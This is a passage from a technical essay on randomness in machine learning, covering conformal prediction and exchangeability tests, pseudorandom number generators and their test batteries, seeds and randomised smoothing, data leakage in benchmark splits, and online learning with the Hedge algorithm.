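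Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman proved in 2003 that something similar is true in general. Consider a problem with few possible labels, and suppose that the data with their true label look i.i.d. Then the ideal conformal predictor rejects every false label almost as strongly as the best predictor that relies on the full i.i.d. assumption. Their result still had unspecified constants, which Vovk removed in 2025. Take any e-value E against the i.i.d. hypothesis that ignores the order of the training examples, and let K be the number of possible labels. There is a conformal e-value E′ such that, for every false label,

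E′ ≥ E / (2.72 · (K − 1) · G),

where 2.72 is Euler's number and G is an e-value against the i.i.d. hypothesis, calculated from the data with their true label. Suppose there are two labels and E is 1,000 for the false one. The conformal e-value is then at least 368/G. If the data really are i.i.d., G exceeds 20 with probability at most 1/20.

The loss is greater for p-values. With two labels, an i.i.d. p-value of one in a million for the false label guarantees only that the conformal p-value is at most about 0.0001 · G. After nine training examples, a conformal p-value is at least 0.1, so in this case G must be about 1,000 or more. An i.i.d. predictor can therefore give p-values far below the conformal minimum only when the data are strong evidence against the i.i.d. assumption.

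Vovk's *Set and functional prediction* (2025) explains the factor 2.72 with an example. Suppose we have seen 99 zeros and want to bet that the next term is not a one. The natural e-value is positive only if the sequence is 99 zeros followed by a one. Under exchangeability it can be at most 100, because a random shuffle puts a single one last with probability 1/100. Under the i.i.d. hypothesis it can be about 270, because no i.i.d. distribution gives this sequence a probability above 0.0037.

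The loss can be large when there are many possible labels, because the bound gets worse as K grows. Vovk shows that some loss is unavoidable here, because a label can encode the bag of all the other labels. A false label can then be evidence against the i.i.d. model but not against exchangeability. The loss can also be large in regression, where the label can be any number and Vovk can limit it only on average. For candidate labels drawn from any distribution, which may depend on the test example, the mean ratio of the i.i.d. e-value to the conformal one is at most 2.72 times an e-value like G. A conformal predictor may therefore do badly on particular false values but not on most of them.

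In the other situation, the data are not i.i.d., so G is large. Vovk calls this anomaly detection rather than prediction. An i.i.d. test may then reject every possible label, showing that something is wrong with the data, while a conformal predictor detects nothing. He leaves open whether the remaining difference between the two kinds of predictor has any practical use.

### Betting on p-values as data arrive

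Conformal p-values can also test the i.i.d. assumption. Once each example's true label is known, we compute its p-value among the examples so far, breaking ties at random. If the data are i.i.d., the latest example is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were. The p-values are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A gambler can bet against the i.i.d. assumption using conformal p-values. Before seeing each p-value p, she chooses a nonnegative function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. Her capital is then multiplied by f(p). With f(p) = 1/(2√p), for example, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies her capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If new examples look stranger than old ones, low p-values keep coming and her capital grows. Her capital over time is called a conformal test martingale. By Ville's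 inequality, if the data are i.i.d., the probability that her capital ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1/100.

Fedorova and Nouretdinov noticed that the bettor can keep a histogram of past p-values and bet that the next one will follow it, instead of betting on low p-values. This strategy makes money from any lasting departure from uniformity, including a surplus of high p-values.

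Vovk tried such strategies on two datasets, starting with a capital of 1 and using the nearest-neighbour score.

| Dataset | Observations | Final capital | Final capital after shuffling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS handwritten digits | 9,298 | 4.71 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0142 |
| Absences from work at a Brazilian courier company | 740 | 100.50 | 0.00841 |

The USPS handwritten digits are clearly not in random order, even though handwritten digits are a textbook example of supposedly i.i.d. data. The strategy in the table bets on low p-values, adjusts how aggressively it bets as it goes, and can sit out some rounds. A simpler version, which averages over many fixed levels of aggressiveness, still reaches a capital of 2.18 × 10¹⁰. Vovk suggests using the capital to decide when to retrain a digit classifier. In this case, retraining would definitely have been desirable after about 2,400 digits.

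The evidence from the courier company is weaker. The records run from July 2007 to July 2010, and the gambler, who bet with a histogram of ten bins, found nothing until at least the 650th of the 740 records. Vovk chose four of the attributes, partly because others seemed subjective to him, and reports that adding two more and changing some settings raises the final capital to 3,447. Such a figure is valid evidence only if someone fixes the settings before seeing the data, so the result is best read as a demonstration of the method.

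A gambler who bets against i.i.d. data slowly goes broke, which makes a later change in the data hard to detect. After the shuffled digits she has 1.4 cents left of her starting dollar, so if the data changed at that point, she would have to multiply her money by about 7,000 to reach $100. Vovk therefore adapts two standard procedures from industrial quality control. The CUSUM procedure raises an alarm when her capital reaches c times its value at some earlier moment since the last alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure invests a new dollar in her strategy at every step and raises an alarm when the total value of the investments reaches c dollars.

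Both procedures will eventually raise false alarms, so their guarantee is weaker. While the data are i.i.d., the expected time to the next alarm is at least c observations, and in the long run at most one observation in c triggers an alarm. Vovk, citing Microsoft's documentation from May 2020, says that the time series anomaly detection module in Azure used conformal martingales.

Only rough bounds are known on how much evidence against the i.i.d. model conformal betting can miss. Suppose that an event concerning N bits has probability at most ε when the bits are independent tosses of a coin, whatever its bias. Vovk proves that some conformal martingale multiplies its capital by at least 1/(1.5 · N^1.5 · ε) if the event happens. For 1,000 bits, this guarantee is about 47,000 times smaller than the 1/ε that one might hope for. He describes the accuracy of such bounds as far from meaningful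 in practice.

### Why a gambler who sees everything cannot win

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that the gambler cannot win by betting directly on binary data instead of on p-values. If she sees every toss of a coin with an unknown probability q of heads, and her bets must be fair or unfavourable whatever q is, then her capital can never increase. Mathematicians call capital under this condition a supermartingale under every i.i.d. distribution.

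The reason is simple. Suppose she has m dollars and would have a dollars after heads and b dollars after tails. Her bet must satisfy

q · a + (1 − q) · b ≤ m

for every q between 0 and 1. When q is close to 1, this forces a to be at most m, and when q is close to 0, it forces b to be at most m. So she cannot gain from either result. The past tosses may show clearly that q is about 0.5, but the condition must hold for every coin after every possible history. Ramdas and colleagues prove the theorem in a more general way. If a gambler's capital is a supermartingale under every coin, it remains one when Reality switches to a new coin before each toss. Such switching can produce any sequence at all, so no sequence can make her richer.

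By de Finetti's theorem, the same limit applies to bets against exchangeability. There are two known ways round it.

### Seeing less

The theorem doesn't apply to the conformal gambler because she sees only the p-values. Consider the alternating sequence 0101…, and let the score of each term be the term itself. Random tie-breaking then gives each 1 a p-value between 0 and the fraction of ones so far, and each 0 a p-value between that fraction and 1. The p-values therefore alternate between roughly the upper and lower halves of the interval. A gambler who bets on this pattern doubles her money on every 1 and nearly doubles it on most of the zeros. After 20 terms she has multiplied it by 184,756, the largest possible payoff for a bet on the order of these terms.

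The random tie-breaking is essential because, as Vovk explains, each change in the bettor's capital would otherwise usually reveal the latest bit. She would then in effect see the whole history, and the theorem would apply to her.

Ramdas and colleagues point out that this method's guarantee holds only if the decision to stop depends on the p-values alone. An experimenter who looks at the raw data and stops when they seem favourable loses the guarantee.

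### Playing against every coin at once

Ramdas and colleagues instead use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is a valid e-value whenever the observer stops. The gambler plays a separate game against each possible coin, starting each with one dollar, and may claim only her smallest balance across the games. If the data come from a coin with a particular q, her claim never exceeds her capital in the game against that coin, and that capital is an ordinary martingale. Ville's inequality therefore still applies, and the observer may use all the data seen so far to decide when to stop.

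For the alternating sequence, she bets in every game that the pattern will continue. The amount she can claim is 1 divided by the highest probability that any coin gives to the sequence so far. After 0, 01, 010 and 0101 the amounts are 1, 4, 6.75 and 16, and after 20 tosses she can claim 2²⁰ (1,048,576). Her claim grows, although no supermartingale could, because the game in which she has the least money can change after each toss.

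A more useful version, which does not need a pattern in advance, divides the average probability of the data under all Markov chains by the highest probability that any coin gives the data. Averaging, rather than using the best-fitting chain, reduces this ratio by a factor of roughly t after t tosses. If the frequency of ones after a one keeps differing from the frequency of ones after a zero, the ratio grows exponentially and soon makes up for that reduction.

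Ramdas and colleagues tested whether rainy days in north London are exchangeable, using 4,404 days of records from January 2007 to January 2019. It rained on 59% of the days, and the e-process clearly rejected exchangeability. In a simulation, 5,000 independent tosses with a 10% chance of a one were followed by 5,000 with a 40% chance. A test designed for Markov chains can detect this change even though the tosses are independent. Most of the ones come from the second half and most of the zeros from the first, so over the whole sequence about 34% of the terms that follow a one are ones, compared with about 22% of the terms that follow a zero. The e-process fell during the first half and then rose to more than 10²⁰.

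If the tosses continued at 40%, this evidence would eventually disappear, because the early tosses would become a negligible part of the sequence. An observer who stopped too late would have no evidence left. Ramdas and colleagues suggest claiming a reduced amount that depends on the highest value reached so far and never falls. In the simulation, this amount would be about 10¹⁷.

They think Vovk's martingales are particularly good at detecting sudden changes, whereas their own method is designed to detect dependence between neighbouring observations. The Markov version extends to any finite set of possible observations. Conformal martingales can also handle images, because the score reduces each image to a rank.

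Every such test misses some departures from the i.i.d. model. In the sequence 00110011…, zeros and ones are equally frequent after a zero and after a one, so the e-process for simple Markov chains tends to 0 and misses the pattern. A version that takes the last two terms into account detects it quickly. Other departures are undetectable by any test. If the first toss comes from a coin with a 10% chance of a one and all later tosses from a coin with a 20% chance, the sequence is not exchangeable, but a single toss contains too little information to reveal this.

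## Are computer-generated random numbers random?

Researchers usually check tests like these on simulated data. The coin tosses in a simulation, like nearly all the randomness in machine learning, come from a short computer program called a pseudorandom number generator. The program starts from a number, the seed, and calculates everything else by fixed arithmetic. In the linear congruential method, which D. H. Lehmer introduced in 1949, each step replaces the current number X with the remainder of aX + c after division by m, where a, c and m are constants. PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy, does this with a 128-bit number and scrambles the result into 64 bits of output.

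Suppose a generator with a 64-bit seed produces a million 32-bit numbers, or 32 million bits. If its program is 10,000 bits long, the program and seed describe the whole output in about 10,100 bits, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is more than 31.9 million bits below that of 32 million typical coin tosses. The next million numbers would add another 32 million bits to the output and almost nothing to the description. If the generator ran forever, its output would be a computable sequence, which cannot be Martin-Löf random. The beginnings of a computable sequence have the lowest possible complexity, up to a constant, so the output would be as far from random as a sequence can be.

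A simple test would detect the generator's output by rejecting every string that the generator can produce from some seed. There are only 2⁶⁴ such strings, so a fair coin produces one with probability at most 2^(64 − 32,000,000). But a computer checking a billion seeds per second would take 585 years to try them all. A data centre with a million such computers could finish in about five hours. With a 128-bit seed, the same data centre would need about 10¹⁶ years.

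### Tests that finish in time

Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, imagine a player betting on a coin that is already spinning in the air. The laws of motion already determine the result, but he still wins only half the time. A pocket calculator would not help him, because the coin lands before he can start calculating. With a camera and a very powerful computer, he might win 51% of the time. Blum and Micali conclude that randomness depends on the observer's computing resources.

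The modern definition keeps Martin-Löf's idea of passing all tests, but it admits only efficient ones. "Efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. A test D reads a string and accepts or rejects it. A generator G stretches a seed of k bits into a longer string, and its output is pseudorandom if, for every efficient test D and every polynomial p,

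|P(D accepts G's output) − P(D accepts coin tosses)| < 1/p(k)

for all large enough k. The first probability is over seeds drawn uniformly at random. Pseudorandomness is therefore a property of the generator with a random seed, not of any single string. Anyone who knows the seed can predict every bit.

Blum and Micali's own requirement was that no efficient program, given the bits so far, can predict the next one noticeably better than by guessing. They credit Andrew Yao with the theorem that this requirement is equivalent to passing all efficient tests. Suppose that a test accepts a generator's 1,000-bit strings 60% of the time and coin tosses 50% of the time. If coin tosses replace the generator's bits one at a time, starting from the end, the acceptance rate falls by ten percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so some replacement lowers it by at least 0.01 points. To predict the bit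 at that position, a program can guess it by tossing a coin, fill in the rest of the string with more tosses and run the test. It keeps its guess if the test accepts and switches it otherwise. Its prediction is right at least 50.01% of the time. Schnorr's theorem connects tests and betting in the same way, but in Yao's theorem both the tests and the gamblers are efficient.

The definition also explains why programs can use these numbers in place of coin tosses. If an efficient program behaved noticeably differently with the generator's output than with coin tosses, the program would be an efficient test that the generator fails. In *Pseudorandom Generators*, Goldreich (2008) makes this argument precise and stresses that it covers every efficient application, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

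Nobody has proved that such generators exist. Goldreich explains that they exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Blum and Micali used the function that takes x to the remainder of gˣ after division by a prime number. Their generator applies the function repeatedly, takes one bit from each result and outputs these bits in reverse order. To predict the next bit, an observer would have to reverse the function, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. For limits on memory rather than time, Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that algorithms whose memory grows like the logarithm of the input's length never need randomness. According to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a version for the proof checker Lean followed.

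### What a battery of tests checks

The generators in scientific software are built for speed and have no such proof. On graphics processors, the machine-learning library PyTorch uses Philox, whose designers started with a cipher and weakened it to make it faster. Programmers rely instead on batteries of statistical tests. The US standards agency NIST publishes a suite of 15, usually run on a million bits at a time. One counts the ones, another counts runs of equal bits, and others look for repeated patterns or try to compress the sequence. A good generator should pass each test on at least 980 of 1,000 sequences, because even a fair coin fails a test at the 1% level about ten times in a thousand.

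TestU01 is a larger and more demanding library. Its most thorough battery, BigCrush, has 106 tests. L'Ecuyer and Simard (2007) introduced the library in *TestU01*. They do not set a fixed significance level, because a generator can always supply more data. They count a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ as a clear failure. If a p-value is merely suspicious, such as 0.002, they repeat the test on fresh output until the result is either a clear failure or no longer suspicious. They also treat p-values very close to 1 as failures, since such values can mean that the numbers are spread too evenly.

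Passing these tests shows only that they detected no flaw in the amount of output tested. L'Ecuyer and Simard point out that no generator can pass every conceivable test. Good generators, unlike bad ones, pass the simple tests and fail only those that are too complicated to think of or too slow to run.

Passing statistical tests is not enough for cryptography. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, found that insecure sample generators from the NIST suite's documentation pass its tests. One of them repeatedly replaces a 512-bit number x with the last 512 bits of 2x² + 3x + 1 and outputs the whole number each time. An observer who sees one block can calculate all the later ones, and the last bit of each block alternates between 0 and 1. NIST (2022) has decided to revise the document and to reject using the suite to assess cryptographic generators.

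### A generator that passed and then failed

Physicists adopted a fast generator called R250 in the early 1980s. It calculates each number from the numbers 103 and 250 places earlier, writing a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues report in *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers* that R250 showed no particular weakness in an array of statistical tests.

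In 1992 Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong showed in *Monte Carlo simulations* that the random number generator R250 could give wrong answers. They used it to simulate the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that point up or down, in a case where physicists can calculate the energy exactly, and the simulated energy was wrong. According to Europhysics News (1993), an older linear congruential generator with known defects gave the right result.

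Mertens and Bauke (2004), in *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators*, explain the failure. The simulation used the Wolff algorithm, which grows clusters of spins that point the same way. For each candidate spin, it draws a random number and adds the spin if the number is small enough. The cluster is complete when no candidates are left, which usually happens after more rejections than normal, so the last numbers drawn for a cluster tend to be large. This would also happen with perfect random numbers, but it would do no harm because later numbers would not depend on earlier ones.

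R250 makes each new number by combining two earlier ones. Suppose the Wolff algorithm adds a spin when the number is below 1/2, so that a first bit of 1 means rejection, and that 60% of the first bits are ones near the end of a cluster. When R250 combines two such numbers, the new first bit is 1 only if the two old ones differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% instead of 50%. The simulation therefore adds too many spins to its clusters. In von Mises's terms, the Wolff algorithm acts as a selection rule that changes the frequency, and none of the standard tests included that rule.

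For a similar generator that adds two earlier numbers, Mertens and Bauke found that multiplying the sum by 5 at each step almost eliminated the errors. Ferrenberg and his colleagues had already concluded, more generally, that researchers must test an algorithm together with its generator, whatever tests the generator has passed. Science News quotes this conclusion in *The Bias of Random-Number Generators*.

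### Seeds in machine learning

The seed used in training a neural network determines its initial weights, the order of the training examples and any random changes to the images. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different networks. On standard image benchmarks their accuracies typically differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, and in reinforcement learning one run may succeed where another fails. Real coin tosses would cause the same variation, so the generator is not to blame.

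Variation between seeds makes comparisons between methods unreliable. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and roughly follows a bell curve. The best of ten runs will then be, on average, about 0.3 points above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 0.5 points. A researcher who tries a hundred seeds and publishes the best result can appear to have improved a method that she has not changed. Reporting the mean and spread over several seeds avoids this. Runs with different seeds are one of the few cases in machine learning where the i.i.d. model is easy to justify, because the experimenter controls the source of randomness.

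A defective generator can also invalidate a guarantee. Small changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Randomised smoothing protects against this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and letting the classifier vote. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

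R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. (In practice one uses a cautious estimate of p.) With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. If noise of the wrong kind raised p to 0.99, the calculated radius would be 0.58, although the classifier would be no safer.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, produced such errors on purpose by tampering with PCG64. NumPy uses one bit of each 64-bit number to decide whether the noise is positive or negative, and their most effective attack made the noise always positive. In a test on 500 images, this attack inflated the radius by more than half for 28% of the images that the tampered and untampered systems classified alike. The largest inflation was 81-fold, compared with 18-fold for a milder version that changed only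 some of the signs.

Dahiya and colleagues report that the NIST suite misses such attacks at its default settings, but whether it detects them depends on the length of the input. For example, making the sign bit always 0 lowers the overall frequency of ones from 50% to 49.2%. Among 100 bits, the minimum that NIST recommends for counting ones, the frequency varies by about five points by chance, which hides the bias. Among a million bits it varies by only 0.05 points, so the bias is obvious. At that length, three of the suite's tests detected every attack they tried, including the mild ones. The attacker must be able to alter the victim's software, so the experiment is no evidence against the ordinary PCG64. It does show that someone who needs normally distributed noise should test the noise itself, with enough data.

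### Shuffling instead of drawing

Even perfect independent draws are not always the best choice. Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each training example or small batch. In the simplest theory, the program draws each example independently from the training set. In practice, programs usually shuffle the examples, go through all of them once, and shuffle again for the next pass, or epoch.

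With n independent draws from n examples, the program misses about 37% of them. A shuffled epoch includes each example exactly once, so it is exchangeable but not i.i.d., like the finishing positions of the seven runners. The benefit is clearest when estimating the average of n numbers. After n independent draws, the typical error is σ/√n, where σ is now the standard deviation of the numbers. After a full pass without replacement, the error is zero.

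The same cancellation helps training. Each example pulls the weights in a slightly different direction from the average, and over an epoch these deviations would add up to zero if the weights stayed still. Because the weights move a little, a small error remains. For smooth loss functions with a single bowl-shaped minimum (strongly convex ones), the error after K epochs shrinks like 1/(nK) with independent draws and like 1/(nK²) with shuffling, apart from logarithmic factors and once K is large enough. After 100 epochs, these rates differ by a factor of 100, ignoring constants. Neural network losses are not bowl-shaped, so this result does not guarantee such a gain for them.

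A seeded generator cannot produce every shuffle of a long list. A list of 21 items has about 5.1 × 10¹⁹ possible orders, but a 64-bit seed has only 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Most orders of any longer list can never occur, though this seems to do no harm in training.

### Points that avoid each other

Independent points leave gaps and form clumps. If we throw 16 of them at random into 16 equal intervals, about 36% of the intervals stay empty on average. To estimate the average value of a function, it can be better to spread the points deliberately. A low-discrepancy sequence does this at every stage, so that each interval contains close to its fair share of the points so far. The simplest is the van der Corput sequence, which writes 0, 1, 2, 3, … in binary and reverses the digits behind the point:

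0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, …

The table compares the errors in estimating the average of x² between 0 and 1, which is 1/3.

| Number of points | Typical error with independent points | Error with van der Corput points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.075 | 0.031 |
| 1,024 | 0.0093 | 0.00049 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.00029 | 0.00000048 |

With N independent points, the error shrinks like 1/√N in any number of dimensions. With a good low-discrepancy sequence in d dimensions, the error is at most a constant times (log N)ᵈ/N if the function does not vary too wildly. In one or two dimensions, this is much better than 1/√N. In ten dimensions, (log N)ᵈ/N is about 250,000 at a million points, so the bound is useless. The method often works well anyway if only a few dimensions matter. Machine-learning researchers use such sequences to choose which model settings to try.

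These sequences would fail almost any test of randomness. The van der Corput points alternate between the lower and upper halves of the interval, so a gambler could double her money on every point. Using these sequences in place of random numbers can therefore give badly wrong results. For example, if we take the van der Corput points two at a time as coordinates in a square, we get (0, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4), (1/8, 5/8) and so on, which all lie on the same line. Using a separate sequence for each coordinate avoids this, if the sequences are designed to be used together.

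With independent points, we can also estimate the error from the spread of the results, which we cannot do with a fixed sequence. A common remedy is to shift the whole sequence by a random amount, wrapping round at 1, and repeat the calculation with several independent shifts. Each shifted point is then uniformly distributed, the points still do not cluster, and we can estimate the error from the spread between the repetitions.

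## Why does machine learning keep assuming i.i.d. data?

When a program draws its own random numbers, the i.i.d. model describes them well. Photographs, medical records and network traffic come from messier sources, but researchers usually model them the same way. Vovk quotes Philip Dawid's remark that 97% of everything in statistics and machine learning still assumes "just a bag of exchangeable goodies", which Dawid found limiting and boring. The 97% is a guess, and nobody seems to have published a proper count, but textbooks give a similar impression. Seldin (2025) says in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that the i.i.d. assumption is "behind everything" in the book before its last chapter, on online learning.

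Online learning is the largest exception to the i.i.d. assumption. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, and anytime-valid tests can do without independence. Research on fairness makes some use of von Mises's selection rules, since a group of people can serve as a rule. By this definition, a lender's decisions are fair to a group if loans are as frequent within it as they are overall. The algorithmic definitions of randomness hardly appear in machine learning.

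### An error rate and its margin

The i.i.d. model defines a classifier's error on new data. If P is the distribution of examples, the classifier's expected error is the probability that it mislabels an example drawn from P. Without P, or another assumption in its place, the new examples could be anything, and there would be no single error rate to estimate.

The other definitions of randomness are less useful here. Any finite string can begin a collective or a Martin-Löf random sequence, so no finite number of errors can rule out either. In game-theoretic probability, someone must first set a price for a bet on each error.

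The i.i.d. model also tells us how far to trust a finite test. Suppose a classifier is right on a fraction A of n test examples, and its true accuracy under P is a. By Hoeffding's inequality,

P(|A − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and get ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test examples this is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, except with probability at most 5%. Nobody needs to know P, and the classifier can be anything from a simple rule to a huge neural network, as long as its makers did not use the test set to build it. (The margin is cautious. For a classifier that is about 95% accurate, the bell-curve approximation gives about 0.4 points.)

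The margin widens if people test many classifiers on the same examples, because each one has its own chance of a lucky result. For M classifiers, we multiply the right-hand side by M. The table gives the margin, in percentage points, that holds for all the classifiers at once with 95% confidence.

| Test examples | 1 classifier | 1,000 classifiers | 1,000,000 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
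| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

These figures assume that nobody looks at earlier test results before deciding what to try next, but research groups competing on a public dataset look at them all the time. Seldin thinks many popular datasets are heavily overfitted as a result, and that the only remedies are to keep track of everything anyone has tried or to collect fresh data.

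Hoeffding's proof uses independence at one step, to replace the expected value of a product with a product of expected values. Kazuoki Azuma later proved a version that does not need independence. Let pᵢ be the probability that the classifier gets the ith example right, given everything that happened before. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is then within 1.4 percentage points of the average of the pᵢ, however they vary. The proof amounts to a betting strategy for Shafer and Vovk's Skeptic at the prices pᵢ. The i.i.d. model adds the assumption that all the pᵢ are the same number, which is also the probability that the classifier gets the next example right. For prediction, the most important part of the i.i.d. assumption is therefore that tomorrow's data will have the same distribution as today's.

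Independence also makes training simple. The probability of a dataset is a product with one factor per example, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per example. Stochastic gradient descent relies on this sum, because it estimates how to reduce it from a small random batch of examples. Language models treat the words within a text as dependent, but their training still adds up the losses of different texts as if the texts were independent. Each term, −log₂ of a probability, is a code length, so training is a form of compression within a chosen family of models. Kolmogorov complexity is not restricted to such a family, but no algorithm can compute it.

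### What shuffling guarantees

Researchers usually make a test set by collecting a pool of examples, shuffling it, and setting some aside, rather than drawing it from the distribution P. Shuffling makes the pool exchangeable but not necessarily i.i.d.

Exchangeability is enough for testing a model. Hoeffding proved that his bound also holds for draws without replacement from a finite set. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 X-rays, trains a classifier on 80,000 chosen at random, and tests it on 10,000 chosen at random from the other 20,000. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 points of the accuracy on all 20,000. This needs no assumption about where the X-rays came from, because the only randomness it relies on is the random choice of X-rays.

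However, the guarantee covers only the hospital's own pool. We can expect the same accuracy on next year's patients, or at another hospital, only if we assume that the new X-rays are like further draws from that pool.

### Later data, copied data and clustered data

Researchers can measure how much this extra assumption matters by replacing the random split with one that resembles actual use. *SEROA* (2026) did this for three programs that identify the type of service behind encrypted network traffic. It scored them by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the types of service. All three programs scored above 90% with a random split, as their original reports had claimed, but only about 75% when trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. The scores fell to between 20% and 50% when the researchers froze the main part of each network and retrained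 only the rest.

The effect can be smaller, and it depends on the measure. *Aeolus* (2025) compared the two kinds of split on flight delays using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen delayed flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. A random split raised AUC by 0.057 on average. It raised one simple neural network's AUC from 0.600 to 0.645, a big difference given that guessing scores 0.5, but the network's accuracy was 69% either way. In *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), a study of how posts and papers spread, a random split improved every method's results on one dataset.

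*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that accuracy can drop on later data because the task itself has become harder, for example when the categories start to overlap. In that case, even a model trained on the new data would do worse.

Copies in the data cause a different problem. Some researchers classify malicious software by turning each program into a picture, with one grey pixel per byte, and papers on the standard benchmarks report accuracies of 97–99%. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificates can produce identical pictures. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier is tested on a picture it was trained on. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined ten such benchmarks and found that in the worst, 50.6% of the test images had a copy or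 near-copy in the training set.

They then built new splits without the copies and retrained standard classifiers on seven of the benchmarks. Accuracy fell by between 3.7 and 10.5 points on five of them and did not change significantly on the other two. Removing copies also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself, so they tested the effect of size by adding more copies of the training images to the training set. Accuracy did not improve. They conclude that the drop came from the test images that had copies in the training set.

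Such copies are common outside malware research too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that 35.2% of the test images in a standard collection of scanned documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The share was 82% for specifications and 2% for file folders. The overall share was almost the same in a second held-out set (35.4%), so the copies came from how the collection was put together, not from an unlucky split.

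The harm from test data leaking into training varies. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) studied programs that rate image captions. One program's training set contained 24.4% of a rival's test set, and training with these duplicates raised its score on that test set by 1.69 points. Training with them also raised its scores on other test sets by about 0.6 to 1.1 points, so leaked answers explain only part of the gain.

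Copies do not necessarily contradict the i.i.d. model either. If a few programs make up much of the malware in circulation, independent draws will repeat them. Recognising those programs should then count towards a classifier's accuracy, and the original accuracy would be the right forecast for a scanner that receives the same mixture. But people usually want to know how well the classifier handles unfamiliar programs, and the original accuracy does not measure that.

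Clusters of similar data points can mislead even more than copies. In a mouse study, researchers may measure millions of cells from a few dozen mice. Cells from one mouse resemble each other, so if researchers split the cells randomly into training and test sets, a classifier can score well by learning to recognise the mouse instead of the disease. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) lists published microscopy and spectroscopy studies that reached nearly 100% accuracy with thousands to hundreds of thousands of measurements from far fewer specimens.

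Suppose that a test set contains 10,000 cells from ten new mice and that, in the worst case, a classifier classifies either all of a mouse's cells correctly or none of them. The test then has only ten independent results, and Hoeffding's margin is 43 points instead of 1.4. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) recommends accounting for such structure when choosing a model's settings and when testing it. The usual way is to keep all of a mouse's data on the same side of the split.

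Using a model sometimes changes the data. Seldin's example is a program that predicts congestion on a network link. If the operator reroutes traffic because of the predictions, the predictions stop being correct.

### Learning without a distribution

Online learning does not assume that the data come from a distribution. In its basic form, a learner plays T rounds with N experts, which might be forecasting programs. In each round the learner chooses one expert to follow, then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. The losses may follow any pattern, including one that an adversary designed in advance. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the single expert with the lowest total loss over all T rounds.

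The Hedge algorithm, a version of which Vovk published in 1990, keeps the regret small. Each expert starts with weight 1. In each round, Hedge picks an expert at random with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies every expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round and η is a fixed positive number.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. Let H be Hedge's total expected loss and B the total loss of the best expert. The final total is at least e^(−ηB), because that is the weight of the best expert alone. In a round where Hedge's expected loss is m, the total is multiplied by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), by the same lemma that Hoeffding used for his inequality. Therefore e^(−ηB) ≤ N · e^(−ηH + η²T/8), and taking logarithms gives

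H − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(T ln N / 2). For 10,000 rounds and 100 experts this is about 152, so Hedge's average expected loss per round is at most about 0.015 more than the best expert's.

No algorithm can do much better, and the hardest case is i.i.d. If all losses are tosses of a fair coin, any learner's expected loss is T/2. The expected loss of the luckiest of N experts is lower by about √(T ln N / 2) when T and N are large.

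A regret guarantee also yields a guarantee for i.i.d. data, through online-to-batch conversion. We run Hedge once through n training examples, with N classifiers as the experts, and save its weights before each example. To label a new object, we pick one of the n saved sets of weights at random and then pick a classifier according to those weights. The expected error is at most that of the best classifier plus the regret divided by n, because Hedge fixed each set of weights before it saw the next example, so that example is a fair test of them. With 10,000 examples and 100 classifiers, the expected error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the best classifier's.

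A theory without a distribution gives the i.i.d. result as a special case, but there are good reasons why it hasn't replaced the i.i.d. model.

- Regret is relative. If the best of 100 experts gets 4,900 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, the guarantee allows Hedge to get 5,052 wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin.
- Hedge needs feedback after every round. A doctor sees the result only of the treatment she gave, and for this case Seldin proves a bound of √(2TN ln N), or about 3,035 for the same numbers. A model that its developer trains once and then releases may get no feedback at all.
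- The guarantee covers the rounds already played. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know how well it will do from now on.

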